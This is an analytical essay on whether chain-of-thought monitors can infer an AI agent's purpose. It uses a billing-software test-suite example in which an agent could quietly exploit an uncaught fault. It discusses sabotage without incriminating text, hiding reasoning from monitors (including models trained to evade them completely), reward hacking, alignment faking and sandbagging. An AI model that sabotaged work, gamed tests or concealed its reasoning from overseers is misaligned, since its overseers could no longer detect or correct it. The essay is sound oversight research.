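# Inferring an AI agent's purpose from reasoning that its task requires

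## What a reasoning trace shows about the work and about its purpose

Most current language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer a question or take an action. An agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. It reads the results and continues until it has finished a job. A trace records the chain of thought, actions and results from one such job. The reasoning trace is the chain of thought alone.

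AI developers use monitors, which are sometimes people but more often other language models, to read traces for signs of misbehaviour. When a monitor flags a trace, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or look at the case more closely (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). The main concern here is sabotage, which is work that deliberately damages the interests of the person who assigned it while appearing to serve them. Because the results of sabotage look like ordinary results, developers have reason to read how the agent arrived at them. In almost every setting of OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

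### From the computation to what it is for

People who argue for relying on reasoning traces tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a model cannot solve a hard enough task without writing down intermediate steps, so a monitor will find those steps in the text. The second is that a monitor that can read the steps can also tell what purpose they serve.

The evidence for the claim about computation is fairly good. Korbak and colleagues derive it from the architecture of current models, in which any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted hints in exam questions and found that when a hint took real work to decode, most of the eleven models they tested rarely followed it without saying so. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic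 Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a language model to grade the chains of thought of five reasoning models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly. One grade, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same output. Average coverage ranged from about 95 to 99 per cent.

Necessary reasoning is reasoning without which the model could not have reached its result. A high coverage score means a reader could redo the work from the text. The score is not evidence of why the model did the work, and Emmons and colleagues distinguish coverage even from whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

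For monitoring to succeed, they write, a model that carries out a harmful action requiring reasoning must have put the corresponding incriminating reasoning into its chain of thought. Their example is a model that writes that it wants full control of the user's computer and will lie to get it. The condition is plausible in that case because devising the lie is part of the work. The model has to think about what the user believes and what would change the user's mind, and it is hard to see how it could write all that down without also writing down its purpose. But the example depends on a harmful action that needs reasoning an honest action would not. When an honest project and a harmful one need the same reasoning, the model can write out every step without writing anything incriminating.

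Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need its chain of thought to solve a task but not to process the property that the monitor is looking for. In their example, a model has to diagnose a patient from laboratory values in unfamiliar units. It may need to write out the unit conversions, but it may then be able to take the patient's age into account in a single internal step, without writing anything. A monitor would see the arithmetic but no mention of age, even though age helped to decide the diagnosis.

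Monitors have often found purposes stated outright. Korbak and colleagues cite traces containing phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". They add that nobody knows how many of these cases reflect a need to write the reasoning down and how many only a habit of doing so. The difference is important because an agent can carry out sabotage without writing that it intends to. They also accept that the trace of a hard task might contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. The problem is somewhat worse than that, because some tasks involve hardly any incriminating reasoning.

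### An agent that shortens a test run

Suppose a company sells billing software and checks every change to it with a large suite of automated tests that takes hours to run in full. The company asks an agent to shorten the run without letting through any fault that the current tests would catch.

A standard way to do this is mutation analysis. The agent makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. It records the results in a table with a row for each fault and a column for each test, which *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls a mutant kill matrix. A toy version might look like this.

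| Seeded fault | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discount applied twice | caught | – | – | – |
| 2. Tax left out | caught | – | caught | – |
| 3. Refund counted as a sale | – | caught | caught | – |
| 4. Refund above the limit goes through | – | caught | – | – |
| 5. Invoice goes to the wrong customer | – | – | – | caught |
| 6. Foreign currency rounded wrongly | – | – | – | – |

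*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) defines a test as redundant if adding it to the others leaves the set of caught faults unchanged. Test C is redundant by this definition because test A already catches fault 2 and test B already catches fault 3. The company can drop C without losing anything the matrix measures. Each of the other tests catches a fault that no other test catches.

Let *M* be the set of seeded faults, *T* the set of tests, and *K*(*T*) the set of faults that at least one test in *T* catches. A test *t* is redundant if *K*(*T* without *t*) = *K*(*T*). The agent needs *K*(*T*) to check this equation. Once it also has *M*, it can subtract *K*(*T*) from *M* to get the faults that nobody would notice. In the toy matrix, the only such fault is fault 6, whose row is empty.

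This work takes a long time when there are thousands of tests and faults. According to *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024), it takes at worst as many runs of the suite as there are seeded faults. The agent then has to search for a small set of tests that still catches everything. A monitor will therefore have plenty to read, though some of the computation may be in scripts that the agent writes and in their output, which are also part of the trace.

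The monitor cannot tell from the trace what the agent will do with row 6. The same paper treats undetected seeded faults as a reasonable proxy for the defects that remain in a program, so a conscientious engineer would report the empty row and suggest a new test. A saboteur could use the row even more directly, because fault 6 is a ready-made edit to the billing code that has just passed every test the company has. Building the matrix is therefore a dual-use step, meaning that it serves the assigned task and a harmful purpose equally well.

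The harmful purpose also needs little additional thought. After hours of necessary reasoning, choosing an empty row is about as easy as taking the patient's age into account once the units are right. The agent might make that choice without writing any reasoning, or make it in a later job that has a separate trace. When the agent hands over the shortened suite, the derivation can be complete and correct, the company has what it asked for, and no damage has occurred.

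### Four questions about the same trace

It helps to ask separately whether the trace is visible, whether it reflects the computation, whether it lets a monitor predict behaviour, and whether it reveals purpose. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make several of these distinctions in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* and show with experiments that answering one question does not answer the next.

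A reader can see only the reasoning that the provider discloses, and some providers release just a summary of the chain of thought. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can drop hesitations and self-corrections or add coherence that the original lacked. If the agent had paused over row 6 and then moved on, a summary might well omit the pause.

Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the result. For example, the agent might write that test C is redundant because tests A and B catch every fault that C catches, when it actually picked C because of an old date in the file name. This reasoning would be unfaithful even though its claim about the tests is correct.

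Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of the agent's behaviour from what it is shown. Here the company might want the monitor to predict whether the shortened suite still catches the same faults.

A reasoning trace may be faithful without being easy to monitor. In the first of their two studies, Li and colleagues gave a model called DeepSeek-14B 200 pieces of code to examine for security flaws. They found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the written step of identifying a flaw, and suppressed it while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest, statistically borderline evidence that the written step had something to do with the answer. A jury of three other models then judged the analyses. Although it had the code, the trace, the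 answer and a reference answer, it gave the right label in 42 per cent of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have been right in 53 per cent. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory overflow that two human experts rejected as technically wrong.

In the other study, by contrast, the researchers added a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer, and a monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the answer did equally well. Seven attempts to find a compact place inside the model where the claim took effect all failed, so the monitor's success did not verify that the traces were faithful. Similarly, the billing company can establish that the shortened suite works by running it on the faulty copies, but it will learn nothing from this about why the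 agent built the suite.

Li and colleagues do not include purpose among the properties they define (their remaining one is whether researchers can trace a behaviour to a compact mechanism inside the model). As a matter of definition, purpose needs no question of its own, since a monitor can take any property as its target. Bürger and colleagues do treat "why" as one type of monitorability. In their example, a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous capabilities, and its wrong answers are worrying only because of the reason for them. In practice, however, a monitor for purpose is hard to evaluate, because evaluation requires cases in which somebody already knows the right answer. An expert can provide that answer when the question is whether a piece of code has a flaw. Purpose raises the same problem that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe for strategic deception in *Difficulties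 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they argue that researchers lack such cases because the label itself depends on claims about a model's beliefs and goals.

### What "purpose" can mean for a model

An agent's purpose can be understood as a pattern in what it would do if circumstances changed, without assuming that it has a human mind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in roughly this way, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

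Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn the idea into a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided that it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants with the intention that they grow, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would change his plan if he were certain to get the money anyway, but not if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money and the car's destruction was a side effect.

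Ward and colleagues give a version that refers only to behaviour, for systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect. Leaving aside some conditions that exclude side effects, the system intended outcome *o* if Γ(*S*) ≠ Γ(*S*ₒ), where Γ(*S*) is what the system does in situation *S*, and *S*ₒ is the same situation with *o* already secured. They tried this on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. By this test, the original answer was intended to get help to the user. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies the same test to a wider range of model behaviour and mentions a parallel notion of belief that makes no claim about conscious experience.

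The company could put its agent through the same exercise by giving it a finished short suite at the start. An agent working only towards a short suite would then have no reason to build the matrix, so one that built it anyway would be working towards something else as well. Giving the agent a list of the uncaught faults would be less informative, because an honest agent would continue the job and a saboteur might too, to keep up appearances. Ward and colleagues allow for such mixed motives by letting several outcomes count as intended together, so the company might have to secure all of them before the behaviour changed.

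On this account, an agent's purpose is a pattern across many situations, most of which never occur. A trace records only one of them, so it cannot contain the whole pattern. It can contain evidence of the purpose, and an explicit statement of purpose would be strong evidence.

The test has its own weaknesses. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to know already how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording shifted the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm. Either way, the intervention changed more than the one outcome it was meant to fix. Telling the agent about uncaught faults could likewise draw its attention to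 them. The results are also likely to contain some noise. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent coped well with changes that left a task equally hard, but objects that resembled goals and had no bearing on the task still affected its behaviour.

Smith and colleagues raise a deeper doubt, about whether behaviour that looks deceptive is meant to deceive. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be misleading its owner, or may simply have learned that whining opens doors. To tell which, one would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. A language model may also be playing a role it takes the prompt to have assigned, and Smith and colleagues think that the facts about current models' beliefs and goals may not determine whether they are deceiving anyone. The billing company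 can tolerate some of this uncertainty. Whether its agent planned to exploit row 6 or had merely picked up a habit of doing so in training, the company needs to know what the agent is likely to do the next time it can edit the currency code.

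## Finding the reasoning that the task forces into writing

Suppose the billing company reads its agent's chain of thought and finds nothing about row 6. The agent may never have considered the empty row, or it may have considered it without writing about it. To judge which is more likely, the company needs to know how much its model can work out without writing its reasoning down.

### Why long computations pass through the text

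Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a transformer runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes the results of the layer below for the current token and all earlier ones, does a great deal of arithmetic on them in parallel, and passes its results to the layer above. After each run through the stack, which researchers call a forward pass, the model adds the chosen token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

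Results only move upwards through a model's layers. If layer 20 works something out while the model processes one word, layer 21 can use it at every later word, but layer 5 never can. Korbak and colleagues point out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text. A model with 40 layers can therefore take at most 40 layer-sized steps in a row before it has to write a token, so a calculation that needs 400 such steps in sequence has to pass through the text at least nine times. A longer prompt does not raise the limit, because it gives each layer more to process in parallel without adding any layers.

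The limit matters only for work in which each step depends on the one before. One simple way to shorten the company's test suite is to pick the test that catches the most faults, cross those faults off and repeat. In the toy matrix, tests A, B and C each catch two faults. If the agent picks A, C catches only one of the remaining faults, and once the agent has also picked B, C catches none. The agent must make the earlier choices before it can know C's final count, and a suite of thousands of tests involves a great many such choices. When looking for an empty row, however, the model can check all the rows at the same time, so a thousand rows need hardly more sequential steps than six.

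Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write its reasoning down from its propensity to think out loud. Monitors benefit from both, but the propensity is easier to lose. It could weaken if a developer penalised long chains of thought, or if the model became aware that somebody was reading them. Neither change would add layers to a transformer, so the model would still need to write its reasoning down on tasks that are long enough.

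He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this argument in *Ceiling of a Task*. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on a task and *c* be the best accuracy that any procedure of fixed depth can reach, which they call the task's ceiling. If somebody replaces the finished chain of thought with text that does not depend on it, such as filler, the model's accuracy cannot exceed *c*. At least *a* − *c* of the model's accuracy therefore depends on what it wrote.

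In one experiment, small transformers had to follow a long series of rearrangements of five objects and give the result. Without written steps, a model can do no better than guess at this task. The models solved it at every length when they wrote out their steps, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of openly available reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. The models seem to have relied on results stated in whole sentences, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read their reasoning.

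Theorems of this kind prove that a limit exists but not where it is. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, took an earlier bound on what one forward pass can do and calculated how long a prompt would have to be before the bound guaranteed failure. For a model with 28 layers, the required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits. The prompts in his experiments had between about a hundred and a thousand tokens, so the limit for any real job has to be measured.

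### How much a model can compute between tokens

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models because designers choose how much computation to put in each layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer measure. It treats the model as a circuit, a network of gates that each perform one simple operation, such as adding two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Adding four numbers takes a depth of 2, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

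The same function can have many circuits, some of them needlessly roundabout, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network that computes a function *f* as

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*),

where *C* ranges over circuits of reasonable size that compute *f*. They then mark the points in the computation that people can interpret, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch of computation between marked points.

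Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived such circuits from the designs of Google's Gemma 3 models and obtained bounds of 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Their automatic calculator builds less efficient circuits, and its bounds for the same models are about 28 per cent higher.

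An upper bound limits how many dependent operations a model can carry out in sequence between two tokens. The model may carry out far fewer, and the bound doesn't establish which tasks can be done within that limit. Several thousand additions and multiplications might amount to only a few steps of what a person would call reasoning, and nobody has counted the operations it takes to notice an uncaught fault and decide to exploit it.

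The figure also depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for Google's Gemma 4 models and for DiffusionGemma, which is adapted from one of them. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over as many as 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, along with lists of numbers that people cannot read directly.

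| Model | What counts as interpretable | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | every token | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | every token | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B A4B | every token and the states between rounds | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B A4B | only the input and the finished block | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma's bound is 1.1 times that of the model it adapts if people can interpret the states between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't. The larger figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut it to about a third. To test whether the states can be interpreted, Engels and colleagues reduced the unreadable numbers to the eight most probable tokens at each position, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Many of the eight were hard to interpret, probably because the low-ranked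 ones were arbitrary. When the researchers instead kept only tokens above a certain probability, most of those tokens were guesses at the final wording at or near the same position. This is decent evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model.

The first two rows of the table show the risk of reading too much into smaller differences. The 31B model has a much lower bound than the 26B model, but both numbers are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the 31B model is shallower.

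Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, avoid judging readability case by case. They count a token as a break in the opaque computation if the model learnt to produce it by imitating material that people understand and the developer has not since turned it into a vehicle for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, they estimate the depth as

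*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17).

With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text would add only 60.

By their count, no openly released model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A developer can apply their rule before training a model, but this means it still counts tokens as breaks if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish, so a model can have a low depth and unreadable reasoning.

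Outsiders cannot calculate the depth of closed models. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also note that Astra's chain of thought is much less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models. They think greater depth may have contributed, although the public evidence does not establish the cause.

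### Comparing success with and without written reasoning

Depth is a property of the model alone, so a company that wants to know whether a particular task requires written reasoning has to test the model on it. The usual method is to run the same model on the task with and without room to reason in writing, and compare how often it succeeds.

Kurtulush tested three fairly small models from 2024 under two conditions. In one they could write up to 2,048 tokens, and in the other they had to answer almost at once, usually within 32. Written reasoning raised their scores on two sets of mathematics problems by 54 to 68 percentage points, but on two sets of mostly factual questions the gain was only 0 to 4.6 points. On programming problems, the largest model gained 23.2 points from reasoning first, while the smallest lost 28.7. The two conditions are less distinct for programming, because the models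 needed up to 256 tokens to write even a short program and could do some of their thinking in the code.

Written reasoning can greatly raise a model's average score without being necessary for every correct answer. The largest model solved 93.8 per cent of the easier mathematics problems with written reasoning and 39.9 per cent without, so it could have solved about two in five without the text. Bürger and colleagues, who distinguish several levels of necessity, therefore use a stricter criterion for individual answers. They treat the chain of thought as necessary only if the model would give the same answer less than 1 per cent of the time when made to answer directly.

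*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines a two-part argument for deploying a dangerous model. The developer first shows that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch the reasoning if the model used it. An error in this kind of comparison would undermine the first part, and Schulz describes how the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

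A test overstates what a model can do without reasoning if it stops the model from reasoning in one place but not in another. A model that cannot use its chain of thought may reason in its answer, and an agent can also reason in other places, such as code comments and notes in files. With remote models, some providers apply reasoning even when the user has switched it off. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which compares 90 models with reasoning on and off, relies on the number of reasoning tokens the models produced rather than the setting.

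A test can also understate the model's unaided ability. The model may underperform on purpose, or the experimenter may ask for a direct answer poorly. Schulz mentions earlier work in which models improved when allowed to produce meaningless filler before answering, so a test that allows no filler might miss some of what they can do internally.

The condition with reasoning can also give misleading results. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 ran out of tokens on between 3 and 25 per cent of attempts at a binary addition task, depending on how the problem was laid out. The main analysis counts these attempts as wrong, and excluding them would raise accuracy by up to 58 percentage points for some problem sizes. An experimenter who overlooked this could conclude that reasoning was useless for a task when the model had run out of tokens before finishing.

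### What happened when following a hint took work

A 2025 paper by Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and others, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, made the comparison central to the debate about monitoring. Several earlier experiments had been discouraging because models often followed a hint planted in an exam question, even a wrong one, and then wrote an explanation that left the hint out. As Bürger and colleagues recount the reply to these results, the models did not need their chain of thought, so it could be a justification for an answer they had already reached internally. Emmons, Jenner and their co-authors expected a monitor to be able to see what a model was doing if the model needed the text to reach its answer.

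They tested this on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot's replication on eleven models from six families follows their design. A simple hint states an answer directly, while a complex hint requires a calculation to find it. For instance, a complex hint might give the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C.

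For each model, Dhoot selected 60 difficult science questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A model that chose the wrong option a hint pointed to was therefore unlikely to have done so out of ignorance. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option and left the hint unmentioned more often than it chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two openly available models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that followed one generally wrote out the decoding.

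The result supports the 2025 argument, but it has two plausible explanations. The models may have been unable to decode the hints silently, or they may have been less inclined to use a hint dishonestly once they had to reason about it. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

It is also an easy case for inferring purpose. Answering a science question honestly never involves adding X to D, so a model that writes the sum reveals that it isn't answering honestly. In the billing job, by contrast, the agent has to write the calculation that the company asked for.

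Dhoot then measured whether the models needed to write in order to decode the hints, using five kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. The score was

accuracy at decoding with a chain of thought − accuracy when forced to answer immediately.

Nearly every model could decode nearly everything in writing, so the models differed in what they could do without writing. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything, while most of the others could not. Two of the openly available models could decode almost nothing without writing. Making a puzzle harder without changing its type usually made little difference. Someone who judged whether a model needed to write out its reasoning by how hard the task looked would often have been wrong.

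Even when models did not need to write out their reasoning, they concealed the hint in fewer than 30 per cent of the cases where they followed it. This helps current monitors, but it depends on the propensity to reason in writing that Korbak and colleagues describe, and Dhoot warns that this propensity could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

### When the necessary text is wrong or unreadable

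A model can need written reasoning to do a task and still make mistakes in that reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every written step. The training examples had valid solutions of up to 15 operations. When the models answered new problems correctly, their written solutions were invalid 0.5 per cent of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6 per cent of the time on problems with 23.

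About half of the invalid solutions to the longest problems contained no error of form or arithmetic. The program caught these only by comparing them with the problem, and the mistake was nearly always a step that used the wrong quantities. Such a step can still lead to the correct answer if the wrong quantity happens to have the right value. The billing agent could likewise reach the correct verdict on test C after reading the wrong row, and a monitor that checked only whether the reasoning was internally consistent would accept it.

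Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on solutions whose opening sentences they had scrambled until they were unreadable. When the first 30 per cent of sentences were scrambled, the model learnt to write a jumble followed by ordinary sentences. It solved 75 per cent of the 15-operation problems, while a model trained to answer without working solved 25 per cent. The working helped, although some of the benefit may have come from the intact sentences. Another model, trained on solutions to entirely different problems, correctly answered 82 per cent of problems of familiar length. Its writing did not help, since the model without working correctly answered 88 per cent.

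Neither model wrote a solution that passed the checks, and only comparison with a model that wrote no working showed which text was useful. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the text reflected the internal computation. Still, the results show that reasoning can be useful without being valid or readable.

Korbak and colleagues expect larger models to reason in ordinary language by default, because the models first learnt from human writing. They also warn that much heavier training for correct answers could weaken this tendency, since such training does not reward a model for being understood. In the later paper that introduced the coverage score, Emmons and colleagues grade legibility separately, since a chain of thought could contain everything a model needed and still be of little use to a human reader.

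More worryingly, a model might write about one thing while computing another. The theorem by He and colleagues partly limits this. Fixed filler can give a transformer more room for parallel work, but it cannot carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. To hide a long serial computation under unrelated words, the model has to vary its words with those results, as in a code. The text would then contain traces of the computation, but a monitor might not be able to detect them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can in principle hide computation undetectably, and they expect that training one to do so would eventually work.

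In 2025, Schulz, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues also tested how much help models need to hide necessary reasoning from a monitor. Specific plans written by people partly succeeded, and an automated search found better strategies. With enough reinforcement learning against the monitor, the models evaded it completely. A task that requires written reasoning makes concealment harder for a model without such training, which is a useful but limited protection.

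### What the billing agent has to write

To apply the comparison to its own job, the company could give the agent a finished matrix with several thousand faults and ask for a short list of tests that catches everything the full suite catches. In one condition the agent could reason and run scripts, and in the other it would have to reply with the list immediately. The company can then check each list against the matrix. The toy version is too small for this comparison, because a capable model could probably look at its six rows and answer correctly without writing out any reasoning.

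If the agent succeeds only when it can write, the company still has to find out whether the necessary work happened in the chain of thought or on a computer the agent operates, which Sheffield and colleagues do not treat as part of the model. A script can keep count of the remaining faults far faster than a model can in prose, so for a large suite the serial work will probably happen on the computer. The agent would still have to write the script, but a monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss it.

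| Part of the job | Does the agent have to write it? | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Planting the faults and running the tests | Yes, since these are actions | Edits, commands and their results |
| Which test catches which fault | Yes, since the later choices depend on it | A file or script output |
| Which faults remain after each choice of test | Yes, unless a script keeps count | Chain of thought or script |
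| The shortened list of tests | Yes, since the company asked for it | Final output |
| Noticing that a row is empty | Probably not | Possibly nowhere |
| Deciding what to do about the empty row | Probably not | Possibly nowhere until the agent acts |

The last two rows need a separate test, because a result for the whole job would give no information about them. The company can show the model the same large matrix and ask it to name one fault that no test catches, without writing out any reasoning or using scripts. If the model nearly always succeeds, a trace that never mentions an empty row is weak evidence that the agent overlooked it. The missing mention is stronger evidence if the model nearly always fails, provided that no script had already listed the uncaught faults. Success would not prove that the model could also choose between reporting the fault and exploiting it without written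 reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues think sabotage is likely to need extended reasoning because it involves planning ahead and avoiding detection. That is reasonable in many settings, but in the billing job the assigned work already supplies much of the planning. The company would also have to repeat its tests for each new model, because a model that can multiply large numbers in a single pass may need to write less about a matrix than its predecessor.

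## Testing whether a necessary trace states what drove the result

The billing company can now find out which parts of the job its agent has to write down. Suppose two short lists of tests catch the same faults, but one leaves the currency code with fewer tests. The agent picks that one because it read in a code comment that nobody maintains currency conversion any more. It could write a long, correct derivation of its list without mentioning the comment.

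*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists necessity as only one of five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work. To find out how often models leave out what influenced them, researchers need cases where they already know the influence. They usually create these by changing one detail of a task and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

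Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built the most extensive suite of monitoring tests so far, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In an intervention test, the researchers change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and a monitor has to judge from the trace whether the change affected the model's behaviour. In a process test, experts list the few ways of solving a problem, such as the theorems that could lead to the answer, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats.

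For the billing job, a process test would check whether a monitor can tell that the agent built a matrix, and an outcome-property test would check whether the monitor can tell that the shortened suite misses a fault. Neither test would cover what the matrix was for. Intervention tests come closest to testing for purpose because they check whether the monitor can tell why the model did something, and the researchers know the answer since they planted the cause.

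A monitor could catch every influence by flagging every trace, so the suite's score also rewards correct clearance. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, apply the same score to their own benchmark and write it as

score = *D* × √(*C*₁ × *C*₀).

*D* is the share of changed behaviours that the monitor detects. *C*₁ is the share of traces it correctly clears when the researchers made their change but the behaviour stayed the same, and *C*₀ is the share it correctly clears when they made no change. The researchers multiply the two clearance rates so that success on the no-change traces, which are easy to clear, cannot make up for failure on the harder ones. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. One that achieves 85 per cent on all three measures scores 0.72.

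The models in OpenAI's suite scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall, according to Duzan and Stickland. OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models of late 2025 as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Scores were very low on one evaluation, Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can tell that a model is siding with a user to please them. That is closer to a motive than most of the influences in the suite.

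Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two large runs of reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI cautions that much larger runs might. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing and the slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each of these models only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

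OpenAI also asked the model a follow-up question after it had finished, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for openly available models that had followed misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 11.8 per cent of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

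### Four levels of necessity

Guan's team did not directly measure whether a model needs its chain of thought, so OpenAI's averages don't show what happens when it does. Bürger and colleagues do measure this. They expand their distinction between needing the text for the task and needing it for the monitored property into four levels.

They illustrate the levels with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. For example, a model might write the expected test results directly into a program instead of making the program work.

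| Level | What the model needs its chain of thought for | Example of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is easy, and so is the cheat |
| 1 | Reaching its result | The model has to reason to understand a hard task and realise that it can't solve it honestly, but can then cheat without further reasoning |
| 2 | Processing the monitored property as well, because the model cannot do this separately | The model considers cheating here and there during hard work, but devotes no step specifically to it |
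| 3.*m* | At least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to the property | The cheat itself is complicated and takes *m* consecutive passes to plan |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table. The number *m* can be small or large, so Level 3.*m* is a scale. Even a high *m* does not guarantee that the plan will be visible to a reader, since the model might write unrelated words while it computes.

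Bürger and colleagues' second example is closer to sabotage. A model expects its developers to train it out of refusing harmful requests, so it pretends to comply during training to keep its preferences. At Level 1, it receives a complicated request and has to reason at length to see that the request is harmful. It can then immediately decide to pretend. A monitor would find careful analysis of the request and perhaps nothing about the decision.

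The billing agent's use of row 6 is probably at Level 1 too, since the matrix is the hard part. An agent would be at Level 2 if it slightly favoured leaving the currency code exposed whenever two tests were equally useful. It would reach Level 3.*m* with a large *m* only with a more elaborate project, such as designing a fault that passes the tests and a colleague's review and takes effect only after an audit.

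### Counting the influences that a model leaves out

To measure how often models leave out an influence, Bürger and colleagues run a task many times with a certain attribute in the prompt and many times without it. In a medical task, the attribute might be the patient's sex. Let *p*₁₁ be the probability that the model gives the correct diagnosis when the prompt includes the attribute and the model can reason in writing. Let *p*₀₁ be the same probability when the prompt leaves the attribute out. Then

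*R* = max(0, *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁) / *p*₁₁

is the smallest share of the correct diagnoses that the attribute must have influenced. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to work out what fraction of cases exceeds the number expected without an exposure.

The articulation rate is the share of correct diagnoses in which the chain of thought uses the attribute as a reason. The monitorability score compares the two figures:

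*M* = min(1, articulation rate / *R*).

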